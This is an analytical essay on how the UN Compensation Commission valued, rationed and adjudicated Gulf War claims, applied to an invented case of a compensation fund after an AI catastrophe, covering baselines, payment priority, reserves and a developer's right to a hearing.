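The UNCC's *Guidelines for the Follow-up Programme for Environmental Awards* (2005) then set up checks on the technical progress and finances of later projects. These were much stricter than the checks on payments to individuals. The programme covered about $4.3 billion of awards to Iran, Jordan, Kuwait and Saudi Arabia, and ran until 2013. Some of the restoration work was still under way in 2014, according to de Silva's *International Conflict Related Environmental Claims* (2014).

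### Were the awards too low?

Payne, a former legal counsel to the environmental claims programme, attributes the low awards largely to weak evidence and inflated clean-up costs. The Saudi shoreline is an example of inflated costs, because the cheaper plan was also better for the coast. The weak evidence is more troubling. Payne points out that a government may be unable to prove real damage because nobody collected the evidence at the time.

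The panel also made some very large cuts without fully explaining them. Jordan sought $526 million for groundwater that refugees had used. The panel accepted Jordan's computer model of the lost water but awarded $1.3 million, because it excluded refugees who might have left Iraq or Kuwait too late to count and valued the water at the average cost of Jordan's conservation projects. Both changes were defensible, but the panel did not publish how much each one reduced the award. De Silva, who also worked on the environmental claims, places the UNCC between victor's justice and an independent court, and argues for more transparency and accountability in future commissions.

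Iraq thought the panel was too generous. It called the valuation methods "novel and untried" and pointed out that the international fund for oil spills refuses to pay on the basis of theoretical models. The panel agreed that the methods were uncertain, but thought this a reason to examine each claim closely rather than reject them all. It accepted Kuwait's model of the oiled shoreline because the results broadly fitted satellite images, photographs and witness statements. When Kuwait used related models to claim $574 million for lost sea life, the panel paid nothing because it could not verify the underlying data and did not have even informal reports of dead fish. Checking models against other evidence is a sensible answer to Iraq's objection, although it favours countries that can afford surveys.

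### Diffuse harm after an AI failure

The UNCC's experience suggests that a commission should fund studies immediately. In the invented case, it could spend $200 million in the first few months, which is 0.5 percent of the $40 billion fund and an average of $5 million per country. Researchers could count cancelled operations, check public records for errors and interview patients while their memories were fresh.

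A commission would need to know what was normal before the disaster. Health ministries could keep monthly figures for deaths, operations and staff, and registries could keep dated copies of land, court and medical records. They should store these on separate systems that the same failure could not reach. Many governments already collect most of this information, so the extra cost should be modest, and the records would also help after a flood or an ordinary cyberattack.

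#### Public records

Suppose 2 percent of the entries in a land registry were wrong before an AI agent altered it, and 5 percent are wrong afterwards. The government should recover the cost of finding and correcting the extra 3 percent. Without an earlier copy, officials would have to check every entry against paper deeds, and some old mistakes would look like new ones. A good baseline, such as a copy from the previous day, can prove the damage and also reduce the cost of repairing it, because a computer could list the changes within hours and officials would only have to separate the agent's changes from genuine sales.

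#### Hospital capacity

A commission could adapt habitat equivalency analysis to hospitals. Suppose a region loses the use of 400 hospital beds in the first year after the disaster, 200 in the second and 100 in the third. Ignoring discounting, it has lost 700 bed-years. The commission could pay to repair the hospitals and to run 140 extra beds for five years, which would also provide 700 bed-years. The extra beds would shorten waiting lists but could not help a patient who died in the first year for lack of an operation, so her family would need a separate award.

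Many hospitals were short of staff before the disaster, so part of the lost capacity would have other causes. The UNCC's panel reduced awards to allow for such causes, and paid nothing when it could not work out Iraq's share of the damage. An AI commission could instead pay for the smallest share that the evidence supports. If experts agree that the failure caused between 30 and 60 percent of the loss, paying for 30 percent would be fairer than paying nothing.

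#### An engineered outbreak

Suppose somebody uses an AI model to help engineer a disease outbreak. The technical inquiry would first have to decide whether a fault in the model had made this possible. If so, health ministries could claim for vaccines, tests and extra staff, much as Iran did for the refugees it took in.

A commission should estimate the death toll by comparing deaths during the outbreak with those in earlier years. If a country normally has 50,000 deaths in a winter, give or take 1,500, and has 54,000 during the outbreak, the excess is between 2,500 and 5,500. If families have already proved 1,500 deaths individually, at least 1,000 victims remain unidentified. At the minimum of $150,000 per death suggested earlier, the commission could award $150 million for them. No family could collect this money, so it should go to the health service for work that prevents further deaths.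 The UNCC's panel would probably have refused such an award, so the commission's founding rules would have to allow it expressly.

Awards for restoration should pay for specific projects. The commission could release the money in stages as auditors confirm the work and take back whatever a government does not spend.

#### What would remain beyond valuation

Some losses would not fit any of these methods. Kuwait sought $23 million for days that people could not spend at the beach or in their boats. The panel agreed that people had probably lost such days, but doubted that anyone could remember the details more than ten years later. Syria sought $1.2 billion for damage to Palmyra and other ancient sites, where nobody could separate the effects of smoke from those of earthquakes, looting and centuries of weathering.

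After an AI catastrophe, sick people might avoid hospitals they no longer trusted, and buyers might doubt a land registry even after it had been corrected. If an AI agent had destroyed the only copy of an archive, no payment could restore it. A survey could ask people what they would pay to avoid such losses, but their answers might depend as much on the wording of the questions as on the harm. The commission could describe these losses in its published findings without pricing them, and pay for steps towards rebuilding trust, such as independent tests of the repaired hospital systems.

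## Paying claimants when the fund falls short

Once a commission has set the amount of every award, it must decide who waits for the money. In the invented case, the valid awards total $160 billion and the fund holds $40 billion. A levy on the AI industry might raise the rest over many years. If the levy failed, claimants would have only the $40 billion to share.

### Four ways to divide $40 billion

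The simplest rule is first come, first served. The commission pays each award in full as soon as it is made, and stops when the money runs out. It never needs to know the total value of the claims, but whether claimants are paid depends largely on how early their claims are decided. A bank with its own lawyers and complete records could collect its full award within months, while a patient whose doctors need two years to judge her lung damage would find the fund empty. Claimants would hurry to file half-finished claims, and governments would press the commission to decide their own citizens' claims first.

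Pro rata payment, which bankruptcy law uses for ordinary creditors, gives everyone the same percentage of their award. In the invented case that is 25 percent, so a bereaved family gets $62,500 of its $250,000. Nobody gains by filing early. But a large company may only have to cut its dividend, whereas the family may lose its home. The rule also rewards exaggeration, because a company that expects 25 cents on the dollar has a reason to claim four times what it lost. People with fixed sums can't do the same, so any exaggeration that reviewers missed would reduce their payments.

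The commission could instead pay individuals in full first. That would take $16 billion and leave $24 billion for the other $144 billion of awards, so companies and governments would get one sixth of what they were awarded. Compared with paying every claimant the same percentage, individuals would gain $12 billion, while companies would lose $6.7 billion and governments $5.3 billion. This is fairer to people with no savings, but it makes payment depend heavily on who counts as an individual. A café owner who trades under her own name would be paid in full, while a neighbour who had registered his café as a company would get one sixth of his award.

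Finally, the commission could pay every claimant up to a fixed amount, say the first $50,000 of each award, and then use the remaining money to pay an equal percentage of each unpaid balance. Suppose 200,000 companies each have an award above $50,000. The first payments would cost $12 billion for individuals and $10 billion for companies, and the remaining $18 billion would cover 13 percent of each unpaid balance.

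| Invented case: rule | Death ($250,000) | Serious injury ($50,000) | Small loss ($2,000) | Company with $6 million award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal percentages | $62,500 | $12,500 | $500 | $1.5 million |
| Individuals first | $250,000 | $50,000 | $2,000 | $1 million |
| Equal first payment of $50,000 | $76,000 | $50,000 | $2,000 | $826,000 |

With equal first payments, the commission would not have to decide who counts as an individual, but the payments would favour small awards over urgent ones. Every claimant with a small loss would collect in full, while bereaved families would get less than a third of their awards. A hotel chain would also have a reason to file a separate claim for each hotel, so the commission would have to count a group of companies as one claimant.

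### How the UNCC rationed its money

In 1991 the United Nations Compensation Commission (UNCC) planned to make pro rata payments to governments whenever the fund could not cover the awards, and left the order of the categories for later. In March 1994, two months before its first awards, it chose a different rule in *Priority of Payment and Payment Mechanism* (Decision 17). The decision required equal treatment, as far as feasible, for similar claimants in the same category, "regardless of the chronological order in which their claims are decided". Every successful claimant in categories A, B and C would also get $2,500, or the whole award if it was smaller, before companies, governments and individuals with larger losses got anything.

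The Governing Council changed the rules several times as it paid off the smaller awards and as the fund's income rose and fell. Gaffey sets out the sequence:

| Rule adopted | Who could be paid | Size of payments |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | Categories A, B and C | First $2,500 |
| 1999 | All categories | Up to $25,000, then up to $75,000 more |
| 2000 | Categories D, E and F | Up to $5 million, then rounds of up to $10 million |
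| 2003 | All unpaid awards | Rounds of up to $100,000 |
| 2005 | All unpaid awards | Rounds of up to $2 million |
| 2009 | Kuwait's last nine awards | Rounds of up to $10 million |

The first phase distributed more than $3 billion to about 1.5 million people. A payment of $2,500 covered the basic departure award in full, but someone who had lost $100,000 received only 2.5 percent of that amount and waited until 1999 or 2000 for the rest. The Council made an exception for injuries and deaths and had paid all of those awards in full by the end of 1996.

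In the second phase, the United Nations Compensation Commission (UNCC) also paid companies and governments, without delaying individuals much. Its *Decision concerning the priority of payment and payment mechanism* (1999) set the same payment amounts for every claimant. A payment of up to $100,000 could complete almost any category C award but covered only 0.2 percent of a company's $50 million award. By September 2000, more than two years ahead of its target, the UNCC had fully paid all category A and C awards on claims filed on time.

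From then on, the United Nations Compensation Commission paid awards in the order it approved them, but its *Decision concerning the priority of payment and payment mechanism* (2002) put the first payment on a new award ahead of further payments on old ones. Paying in order of approval seems to contradict Decision 17, but under the 2002 rule a company with a slow panel still got its first $5 million before a company with a fast panel got its next $10 million. Environmental studies also had priority, presumably because the evidence would not last.

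This system left the largest awards until the end. After a payment of $655 million in October 2005, the United Nations Compensation Commission (UNCC) had only 85 awards left to pay off, but they were worth $32.4 billion, more than 60 percent of everything it had awarded (United Nations Compensation Commission, 2005). It finished paying individuals in 2006. After that, claimants still owed more than $500 million could receive no more than $2 million a quarter while the UNCC paid smaller balances and environmental awards (UN Geneva, 2007). By 2010, the nine remaining awards all belonged to Kuwait (UN Geneva, 2010).

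### Kuwait's oil award and the missing interest

The last of the nine was the Kuwait Petroleum Corporation's award of $14.7 billion, which the Governing Council approved in 2000 and which made up 28 percent of all the money the UNCC awarded. When the UNCC had paid everyone else, it still owed the corporation about $10.1 billion, according to UN News' *UN panel pays out over $1 billion in reparations for Iraq's invasion*. *Introductory Note to Governing Council Decision 277 (U.N. Compensation Comm'n)* (Bettauer, 2022) records that the final $629 million arrived on 13 January 2022.

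Kuwait could withstand the delay, and it was reasonable to pay a state oil company last. But in the United Nations Compensation Commission's *Awards of Interest* (1993), the Governing Council had decided that claimants would receive interest from the date of the loss until the date of payment, at a rate that compensated them for not having the money. The UNCC would pay the interest after the awards themselves, and the Council would work out the method "at the appropriate time".

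The Governing Council of the UN Compensation Commission never settled how to pay interest on its awards. UN auditors asked the secretariat to remind the Council that it had made no decision. In March 2005, with $52.1 billion awarded and only about $19 billion paid, the Council resolved to take no further action. The UN Board of Auditors' *Report of the Board of Auditors on the implementation of its recommendations* (2005) explains that UN lawyers had already advised that any interest would be Iraq's debt, not the UN's. The Council had a practical excuse, since calculating interest for 1.5 million claimants would have kept the commission open for years and it had no money to pay that interest.

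The cost to Kuwait was still large. At 3 percent simple interest, the oil award would have earned about $440 million a year before the first payment. Iraq had no financial reason to hurry. It still owed more than $4 billion when it stopped contributing in 2014, and the pause of more than three years did not increase its debt.

### What a delayed payment is worth

A payment in ten years is worth less than the same payment today, because in the meantime the claimant has to borrow or goes without what the money could have earned. The usual formula is:

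value today = payment / (1 + r)ⁿ

Here r is the yearly discount rate and n is the number of years. The right rate depends on the claimant. The borrowers in this table are only examples.

| Claimant | Discount rate | Value today of $1,000 in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Rich government | 3% | $744 |
| Large company | 5% | $614 |
| Small shop | 10% | $386 |
| Family that relies on a moneylender | 20% | $162 |

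At a 5 percent annual discount rate, a bereaved family that waited ten years for its entire $250,000 would receive the equivalent of about $153,000, although the UNCC would record the award as "paid in full".

Delay also changes the comparison between paying every claimant the same percentage and paying individuals first. Suppose the levy brings in $10 billion at the end of each year and the commission pays no interest. The missing $120 billion would then take 12 years to arrive. At a 5 percent discount rate, equal percentages would make every award worth 80 cents on the dollar. Paying individuals first would give them their full awards at once and make everyone else's worth 78 cents on the dollar. Companies and governments would lose about two cents on the dollar by letting individuals go first, or eight if the levy failed. For a family that borrows at 20 percent, equal percentages would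 reduce the award's value to 53 cents on the dollar.

This is a strong reason to pay individuals first. It also means the commission needn't pay them interest, provided it decides their claims quickly.

### Reserves for late claims

Every rule so far assumes that the commission knows the total awards, but it will have to start paying before it does. If it paid 25 percent of each award immediately and the awards turned out to total $200 billion, it would need $50 billion. The International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds (IOPC Funds), which compensate victims of oil-tanker spills, face this problem regularly because they have a fixed limit for each spill. They begin with a cautious percentage and raise it when they can. After the *Erika* spill off France, they raised payments from 80 to 100 percent of claims once the total was less uncertain, as Liability Risk and Insurance's *Fund agrees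 to pay 100% of Erika claims* reports.

Paying too little at first is easier to correct than paying too much. The UNCC found about $83 million in duplicate and excessive awards, of which it had already paid $74.9 million. Claimants returned only a small amount, according to Gaffey, largely because so much time had passed. The UNCC also deducted money from awards it still owed to governments, but eventually wrote off $30.1 million.

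Some people can't claim on time because they don't yet know what has happened. In December 2003, Kuwait asked to file claims for 605 people whom Iraqi forces had detained. According to the United Nations Compensation Commission (2005), their families had believed they were still alive in Iraq, but Iraq had executed them. The Commission's Governing Council approved nearly all of these claims, for $161 million. According to the United Nations, it also approved about $100 million at the same meeting for late claims by Palestinians and others. Together these awards came to only 0.5 percent of the Commission's total.

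That would be $800 million in the invented case, but illness could cost far more. The reopened September 11 fund has awarded over two and a half times as much as the first one. If late claims for death and injury after the AI disaster exceeded the early ones by the same ratio, they would add more than $26 billion. That is unlikely after a blackout, because most people injured in one know it within days. Still, a patient who missed a cancer screening because of the disaster may not learn for years that the delay harmed them.

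A reserve of $2 billion, 5 percent of the fund, would cover 8,000 more deaths or 40,000 more serious injuries. If individuals were paid first, the reserve would reduce the initial payment to companies and governments from 16.7 to 15.3 percent. The commission could release any money it didn't need as the estimates improved. It should avoid holding too much, since money in reserve can't help someone who needs treatment now. In mid-2005 the UNCC was taking in about $270 million a quarter and paying out only $200 million, as RFE/RL reported, while Kuwait called for payments to continue without interruption.

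No affordable reserve would cover $26 billion. The commission should therefore use new levy money to pay people who discover an injury late before it pays companies their remaining balances. Otherwise the late claimants would bear the shortage, as they briefly did when the September 11 fund cut its awards. The time limit for these claims should run from the day the claimant could have known of the harm. Starting it at the disaster would encourage worried patients to file just in case.

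### Whether insurers and rich states should wait

Governments sometimes agree to be paid last so that other victims receive more. The IOPC Funds' *Guidance for Member States* (2014) lists "standing last in the queue" first among the measures a government should consider after a spill. After the *Hebei Spirit* spill in South Korea in 2007, the fund was paying 35 percent of each accepted claim, and several central and local government agencies stood last, according to the IOPC Funds (2019). After the *Prestige* spill, the fund paid 15 percent in general but 30 percent in France, on condition that the French state waited to be paid (IOPC Funds, 2016). Claimants in Spain eventually received 15.22 percent, according to the Comité Maritime International's *The IOPCFunds* (2023).

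France had a good reason to agree, because its own fishermen and hotels received the money. In a worldwide fund, a rich state that waited would mostly be helping foreigners. The case for asking it to wait is that waiting costs it least. At the rates in the table above, ten years without interest takes about a quarter off the value of a rich state's award, but more than 60 percent off the award of a poor state that borrows at 10 percent.

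An insurer that has compensated a hospital usually takes over the hospital's claim. Because the insurer has collected premiums for bearing this kind of loss, it is reasonable to pay it after claimants who have received nothing. However, an uninsured company would then be paid before the insurer of a competitor that had been careful enough to buy cover. Insurers would expect this and charge more for AI cover, or withdraw more of it. The commission could reduce the problem by paying insurers interest on their postponed awards.

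Suppose that in the invented case insurers hold $20 billion of the awards, rich governments hold $40 billion, and both groups are paid last. The commission pays individuals $16 billion and sets aside the $2 billion reserve. It also pays the first $10,000 of each of the 200,000 other company awards, which costs another $2 billion and helps the neighbour with the registered café. The remaining $20 billion covers 24 percent of what the commission still owes to other companies and poorer states, so they get almost as much as they would under equal percentages.

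Insurers and rich governments would get nothing from the first $40 billion. With the same levy, they would wait more than six years for their first payment and about twelve for their last. Without interest, the delay would reduce the value of each dollar to about 75 cents for the governments and a little over 60 cents for the insurers. Rich governments would have a lot of influence over the rules, and their finance ministries would probably resist. They are more likely to agree if the founding treaty promises interest and fixes the rate, which the UNCC's 1992 decision did not do.

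## The respondent's right to be heard

Iraq paid for every award made by the United Nations Compensation Commission, a total of $52.4 billion, but it had no seat on the Governing Council and little say in how the commission arrived at that amount.

### What Iraq could and could not do

In May 1991 the Secretary-General proposed that the UNCC inform Iraq of all claims and let it comment on them. The Security Council left the question to the Governing Council, whose members argued about it for months. An early draft of the rules would have given Iraq the names of the claimant companies and governments, their legal arguments where appropriate, and 180 days to reply. According to de Silva, the United States thought this gave Iraq too prominent a role. It blamed Iranian delaying tactics for the slow progress of the tribunal in The Hague and did not want to repeat the experience.

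Under the final rules, Iraq could submit "additional information and views" on the secretariat's quarterly summary reports. The drafters avoided the word "comments" because it sounded too much like a legal right. Iraq responded to many of the reports, even though they named no claimants. A report might say only that a government had claimed for damage to its desert, and that government could have been Iran, Kuwait or Saudi Arabia.

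| Type of claim | What Iraq saw | How it could answer |
|---|---|---|
| Small individual claims | Summary reports and some sample cases | Written views |
| Most larger claims | Summary reports | Written views |
| Claims a panel considered unusually large or complex | The file, if the panel sent it | Written response, sometimes a hearing |
| Later environmental claims | Files, scientific studies and claimants' answers to the panel | Written response, hearing and meetings with the panel's experts |

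Under the UN Compensation Commission's *Decision Concerning Further Procedures for Review of Claims Under Article 38* (1995), each panel decided for itself which claims were unusually large or complex. By February 2000, 15 panels had recommended awards, and 13 of them had sent Iraq either no claim files or only those for selected large claims. Apart from the environmental panel, only three panels invited Iraq to hearings.

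Iraq could address the Governing Council of the UN Compensation Commission, but it did not choose any commissioners and had no right to respond to a panel's recommendations before the Council voted on them or to appeal afterwards. The Council corrected errors in awards, but neither side could reopen the merits of a decision. By 2004 the Commission had reached its 27th report on such corrections.

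### The well-blowout claim

In 1993 the Kuwait Oil Company claimed $951 million for putting out oil-well fires and sealing the damaged wells. A UN Compensation Commission panel treated the claim as unusually large or complex, sent the company detailed questions and asked Iraq for a response, according to the Commission's *Executive Summary of the Report and Recommendations Made by the Panel* (1996). The panel also sent a team to Kuwait for six days to check invoices and accounts that the company had not submitted.

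Iraq replied that allied bombing had caused the fires and that the losses were therefore not a direct result of its invasion. It also challenged the company's documents, witnesses and costs. On 26 July 1996, three days before the hearing, Iraq asked the Governing Council for the right to defend itself in large claims with lawyers and experts of its choice, and to pay them with its own money, which the UN controlled. It also asked the panel for more time. Its delegates attended the hearing as "observers under protest" and stopped attending on the third day, when the panel refused to postpone.

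The panel found that Iraqi explosives had caused most of the fires. It added that the UNCC's rules made Iraq liable for military operations by either side. Iraq would therefore have lost this argument even if it had proved that allied bombs started every fire, and better lawyers could have helped it only with the costs.

The panel awarded $610 million, 64 percent of the claim. It rejected only about $3 million outright and moved the other $338 million to the company's other claims, mostly because the company had kept using the equipment for reconstruction. The gap between what claimants sought and what they won is therefore an unreliable measure of how strictly the UNCC tested a claim.

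### Money for a defence

Iraq waited more than four years for an answer to its request. The Governing Council referred the matter to the Security Council, which sent it back in 2000. That December the Governing Council decided that panels should send Iraq the files of claims above $100 million and some smaller ones, and hold hearings on claims of $1 billion or more. It also gave Iraq an extra six months to answer claims above $1 billion. De Silva attributes the change partly to pressure from the environmental panel and its staff, and partly to politics. France and Russia wanted to resume trade with Iraq, and the United States could no longer rely on their support.

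In June 2001 the Council agreed to spend up to $5 million on lawyers and scientists to help Iraq answer the environmental claims. The money came from the compensation fund, and so ultimately from Iraq. The Council approved another $4 million in the UN Compensation Commission's *Decision concerning the continuation of technical assistance to Iraq* (2004). The help arrived too late for the first two instalments of claims, and Iraq never got the right to inspect the damaged sites.

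Even so, Iraq's participation made a difference. *Reflections on the United Nations Compensation Commission Experience* (de Silva, 2016) reports that the panel upheld some of Iraq's objections when governments increased their claims. Some of Iraq's scientific criticisms also matched those of the panel's own experts and led to findings against claimants. But the last instalments also contained the claims that were hardest to prove, so the low awards were not due only to Iraq's lawyers.

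### Victor's justice or a practical compromise

Critics, especially Iraq's lawyers, called the restrictions victor's justice. The Governing Council always included the United States, Britain and France, which had fought Iraq and whose companies and citizens had claims. In 2000 France and Russia held up Kuwait's largest oil award while they sought a cut in Iraq's contributions to the fund. This bargaining helped Iraq, but a court that delayed a judgment for such a reason would lose credibility.

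The critics' other main complaint was that nobody with an interest in finding mistakes had read most of the files. The secretariat checked the files, but an opposing party might have caught some of the duplicate and excessive awards before the UNCC paid them.

Wooldridge and Elias (2003), in *Humanitarian considerations in the work of the United Nations Compensation Commission*, defend the UNCC's procedure. Both worked for the UNCC. They stress that the panels looked for evidence themselves instead of waiting for two sides to present it. Claimants also had a limited role, and many could submit evidence only once. Iraq's liability was already settled, the commissioners were independent, and the UNCC refused most of the money that claimants sought.

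In *Dispute System Design*, McGovern (2009), who helped design the UNCC's procedures for individual claims, thinks Iraq's limited role probably did not change the total it paid, but probably affected individual awards and made the process less legitimate. His view of the total is a guess, because nobody can rehear the claims with a full defence. Iraq's arguments helped reduce some environmental awards, so a full defence might have reduced others.

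The UNCC could have given Iraq a full defence in the largest claims and still used its faster methods for everything else. The 85 awards still unpaid in October 2005 accounted for most of the money, and even at the pace of the tribunal in The Hague, 85 cases would have taken less than two years. The arguments for the UNCC's approach do not apply to the largest claims. The best one is that full hearings for its thousands of company and government claims would have taken generations. De Silva also accepts that there were good reasons to keep Iraq out of the individual claims, including the risk that it would retaliate against claimants.

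### The eight-part test

Van Houtte and Yi judge mass-claims bodies by eight standards, which they base on the right to a fair trial in the European Convention on Human Rights. The Convention does not bind the UNCC, so they use it only as a "litmus test". They conclude that such bodies respect due process in their own way, but they write mostly from the claimants' side, and van Houtte had worked at the UNCC. The results look worse once Iraq's position counts too:

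| Standard | UNCC's result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Pass for most claimants | Free filing, although some stateless people waited years |
| Exclusivity | Pass | Claimants could still go to court |
| Conduct of proceedings | Fail in most claims | Iraq could not see or answer the evidence |
| Impartiality | Pass for panels, fail for the Governing Council | Independent experts, but political control of awards |
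| Reasonable time | Pass | 2.7 million claims in about 14 years |
| Fairness of decisions | Pass for large claims, rough for small ones | Individual valuation or fixed sums |
| Finality | Bare pass | Due process does not require an appeal, and the UNCC offered none |
| Implementation | Slow pass | Full payment by 2022, but no interest |

Mass-claims commissions have failed most clearly in how they conduct proceedings. The European Court of Human Rights expects each side to have a chance to know and answer the other's evidence. Van Houtte and Yi acknowledge that mass-claims rules usually favour claimants "somewhat", but this understates the imbalance, since the respondent often did not know who was claiming.

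Van Houtte and Yi consider the Governing Council's approval of every award a safeguard of independence, since it added another check. From Iraq's point of view, it gave the final decision to states that had fought Iraq. The panels' independence was better protected. By Van Houtte and Yi's count, there were 59 commissioners, none from Iraq or Kuwait. Commissioners could have no financial interest in their panel's claims, and could not advise a claimant on the process for two years after they left.

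Other programmes allowed more review of their decisions than the UNCC did. The commission that returned homes after the Bosnian war would reconsider a decision if somebody produced new evidence, and the German forced-labour programme had an appeals body. The Holocaust-era insurance commission received about 2,200 appeals, or 2.4 percent of its claims. A mass-claims body can evidently allow appeals without being overwhelmed, but those appeals came from claimants, and a company facing a $160 billion bill would have more reason to appeal.

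### Why a developer needs a hearing

No court could overrule the UNCC on Iraq's behalf, but a developer would have many courts to turn to, because most countries protect companies' property. Even a Security Council resolution might not prevent such challenges. In 2003 the Council ordered states to seize the assets of senior officials of Saddam Hussein's government and of companies they controlled. Switzerland moved to confiscate the property of Montana Management, a Panamanian company listed under the resolution, and Swiss courts refused to examine whether the listing was justified. In 2016 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Switzerland because the company and its director had never had a genuine chance to show that the listing was arbitrary.

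If an AI commission treated a developer as the UNCC treated Iraq, the developer could ask courts to block collection wherever it had assets. Arbitration would not solve this, because under the New York Convention a court can refuse to enforce an award against a party that was unable to present its case. Claimants therefore have a practical interest in the developer getting a fair hearing.

A developer would also know far more than Iraq, which could not check Kuwait's invoices. It would hold the best evidence about its own model, and could withhold that evidence while attacking the gaps in everyone else's. Its right to see the claimants' evidence should therefore depend on disclosing its own. The programmes of the 1990s offer some precedent, since insurers had to search their records even when a claimant had no documents, and the Swiss accounts tribunal could order banks to produce evidence.

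### Challenging methods and samples

In the invented case, the developer cannot sensibly contest 3 million awards of $2,000 each. It should instead be a full party to the technical inquiry and have the right to challenge the commission's rules, formulas and samples before they take effect. The commission would give it the files of all 2,401 sampled claims, with names removed.

Suppose the developer's experts show that 25 percent of the sampled claims are invalid rather than 20 percent. With 3.75 million claims filed, the estimated number of invalid claims would rise by 187,500, and the estimated bill would fall by $375 million. The commission would then have to tighten its checks. One such challenge, if successful, would be worth more to the developer than years of arguing over individual shops' claims.

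Hearing the developer risks delaying payments, so the commission should set short deadlines and keep paying individuals during any later challenge. If the developer then proved that its system had not caused a blackout for which 50,000 people had each received $2,000, the commission would deduct $100 million from the developer's debt and let the recipients keep the money. That amount is 0.25 percent of the $40 billion fund, which is an acceptable cost for paying people promptly.

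### Files, judges and appeals

For larger claims, the developer should receive the whole file. The commission might set the threshold at $10 million, allow 90 days for a written answer, and hold full hearings for the 500 or so largest claims. Some files will contain medical records or a hospital's security plans. Independent lawyers could read these for the developer without passing them on, as special advocates do with secret evidence in British courts. This solution is imperfect because the lawyers cannot ask the developer about the details that matter most.

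The developer may be unable to pay for a defence if governments have frozen its accounts. The commission could release $100 million for lawyers and experts, a quarter of one percent of the fund. Victims would resent this, but they would lose more if a court later refused to enforce the commission's awards because the developer had been unable to defend itself.

Governments should not choose the people who decide their own $64 billion of claims. In Bosnia, the president of the European Court of Human Rights appointed three of the property commission's nine members. For an AI disaster, an outside judge could appoint all the commissioners, and the developer could object to any appointee with a conflict of interest. Governments could still write the general rules, but they should not be able to change individual awards.

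Both sides should be able to appeal awards above $100 million for errors of law, faulty methods or clear mistakes of fact. An appeal panel that decided 50 appeals a year from documents would take five years to decide 250, though most of that time could overlap with the tribunal's ten years of hearings. To discourage appeals meant only to delay payment, the developer should pay the undisputed part of an award at once and deposit the rest in an account that earns interest for the winner. A developer close to bankruptcy could not do this, so the panel would need the power to accept a smaller deposit. The panel should decide any appeal against the technical inquiry's findings first, because all the large awards depend on them.

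### Inspecting the model

The inquiry would need the exact model, its logs, the results of safety tests and any internal warnings. The developer would have good reasons not to hand these over freely, because they contain trade secrets and users' private conversations, and a leaked model could let somebody repeat the disaster.

Court disputes over software show that protected access to source code can work, but the experts need enough time. When drivers claimed that Toyota cars had accelerated by themselves, NASA engineers studied the electronics for ten months and in 2011 reported no electronic cause. An expert for the victims later spent more than a year examining the source code in a secure room. He told an Oklahoma jury that faults in the code could cause unintended acceleration, and in 2013 the jury found Toyota liable.

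A large AI model may be too big to run in a locked room with a few computers. The inquiry might have to test it in the developer's own data centre, where the developer could substitute a safer version. Regulators can guard against this before any disaster by having each developer deposit a cryptographic hash of every model it releases. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one number in the model would almost certainly produce a different code. Inspectors could then check that they had the right version, if the developer had kept a copy.

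The software companies and hospitals should have the same duty to disclose as the developer, which may need their logs to prove that somebody else caused the failure. Executives who fear prosecution may refuse to talk, so the inquiry could promise that prosecutors will not use what they say, while leaving prosecutors free to use documents. The inquiry should also hear the developer before presuming that missing logs would have helped the claimants, because the developer may have lost them in the disaster.

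If the developer walked out anyway, as Iraq did in 1996, the commission could continue without it. If the developer later asked a court to block collection, its case would be much weaker because it would have had the files, money and time to answer the claims.
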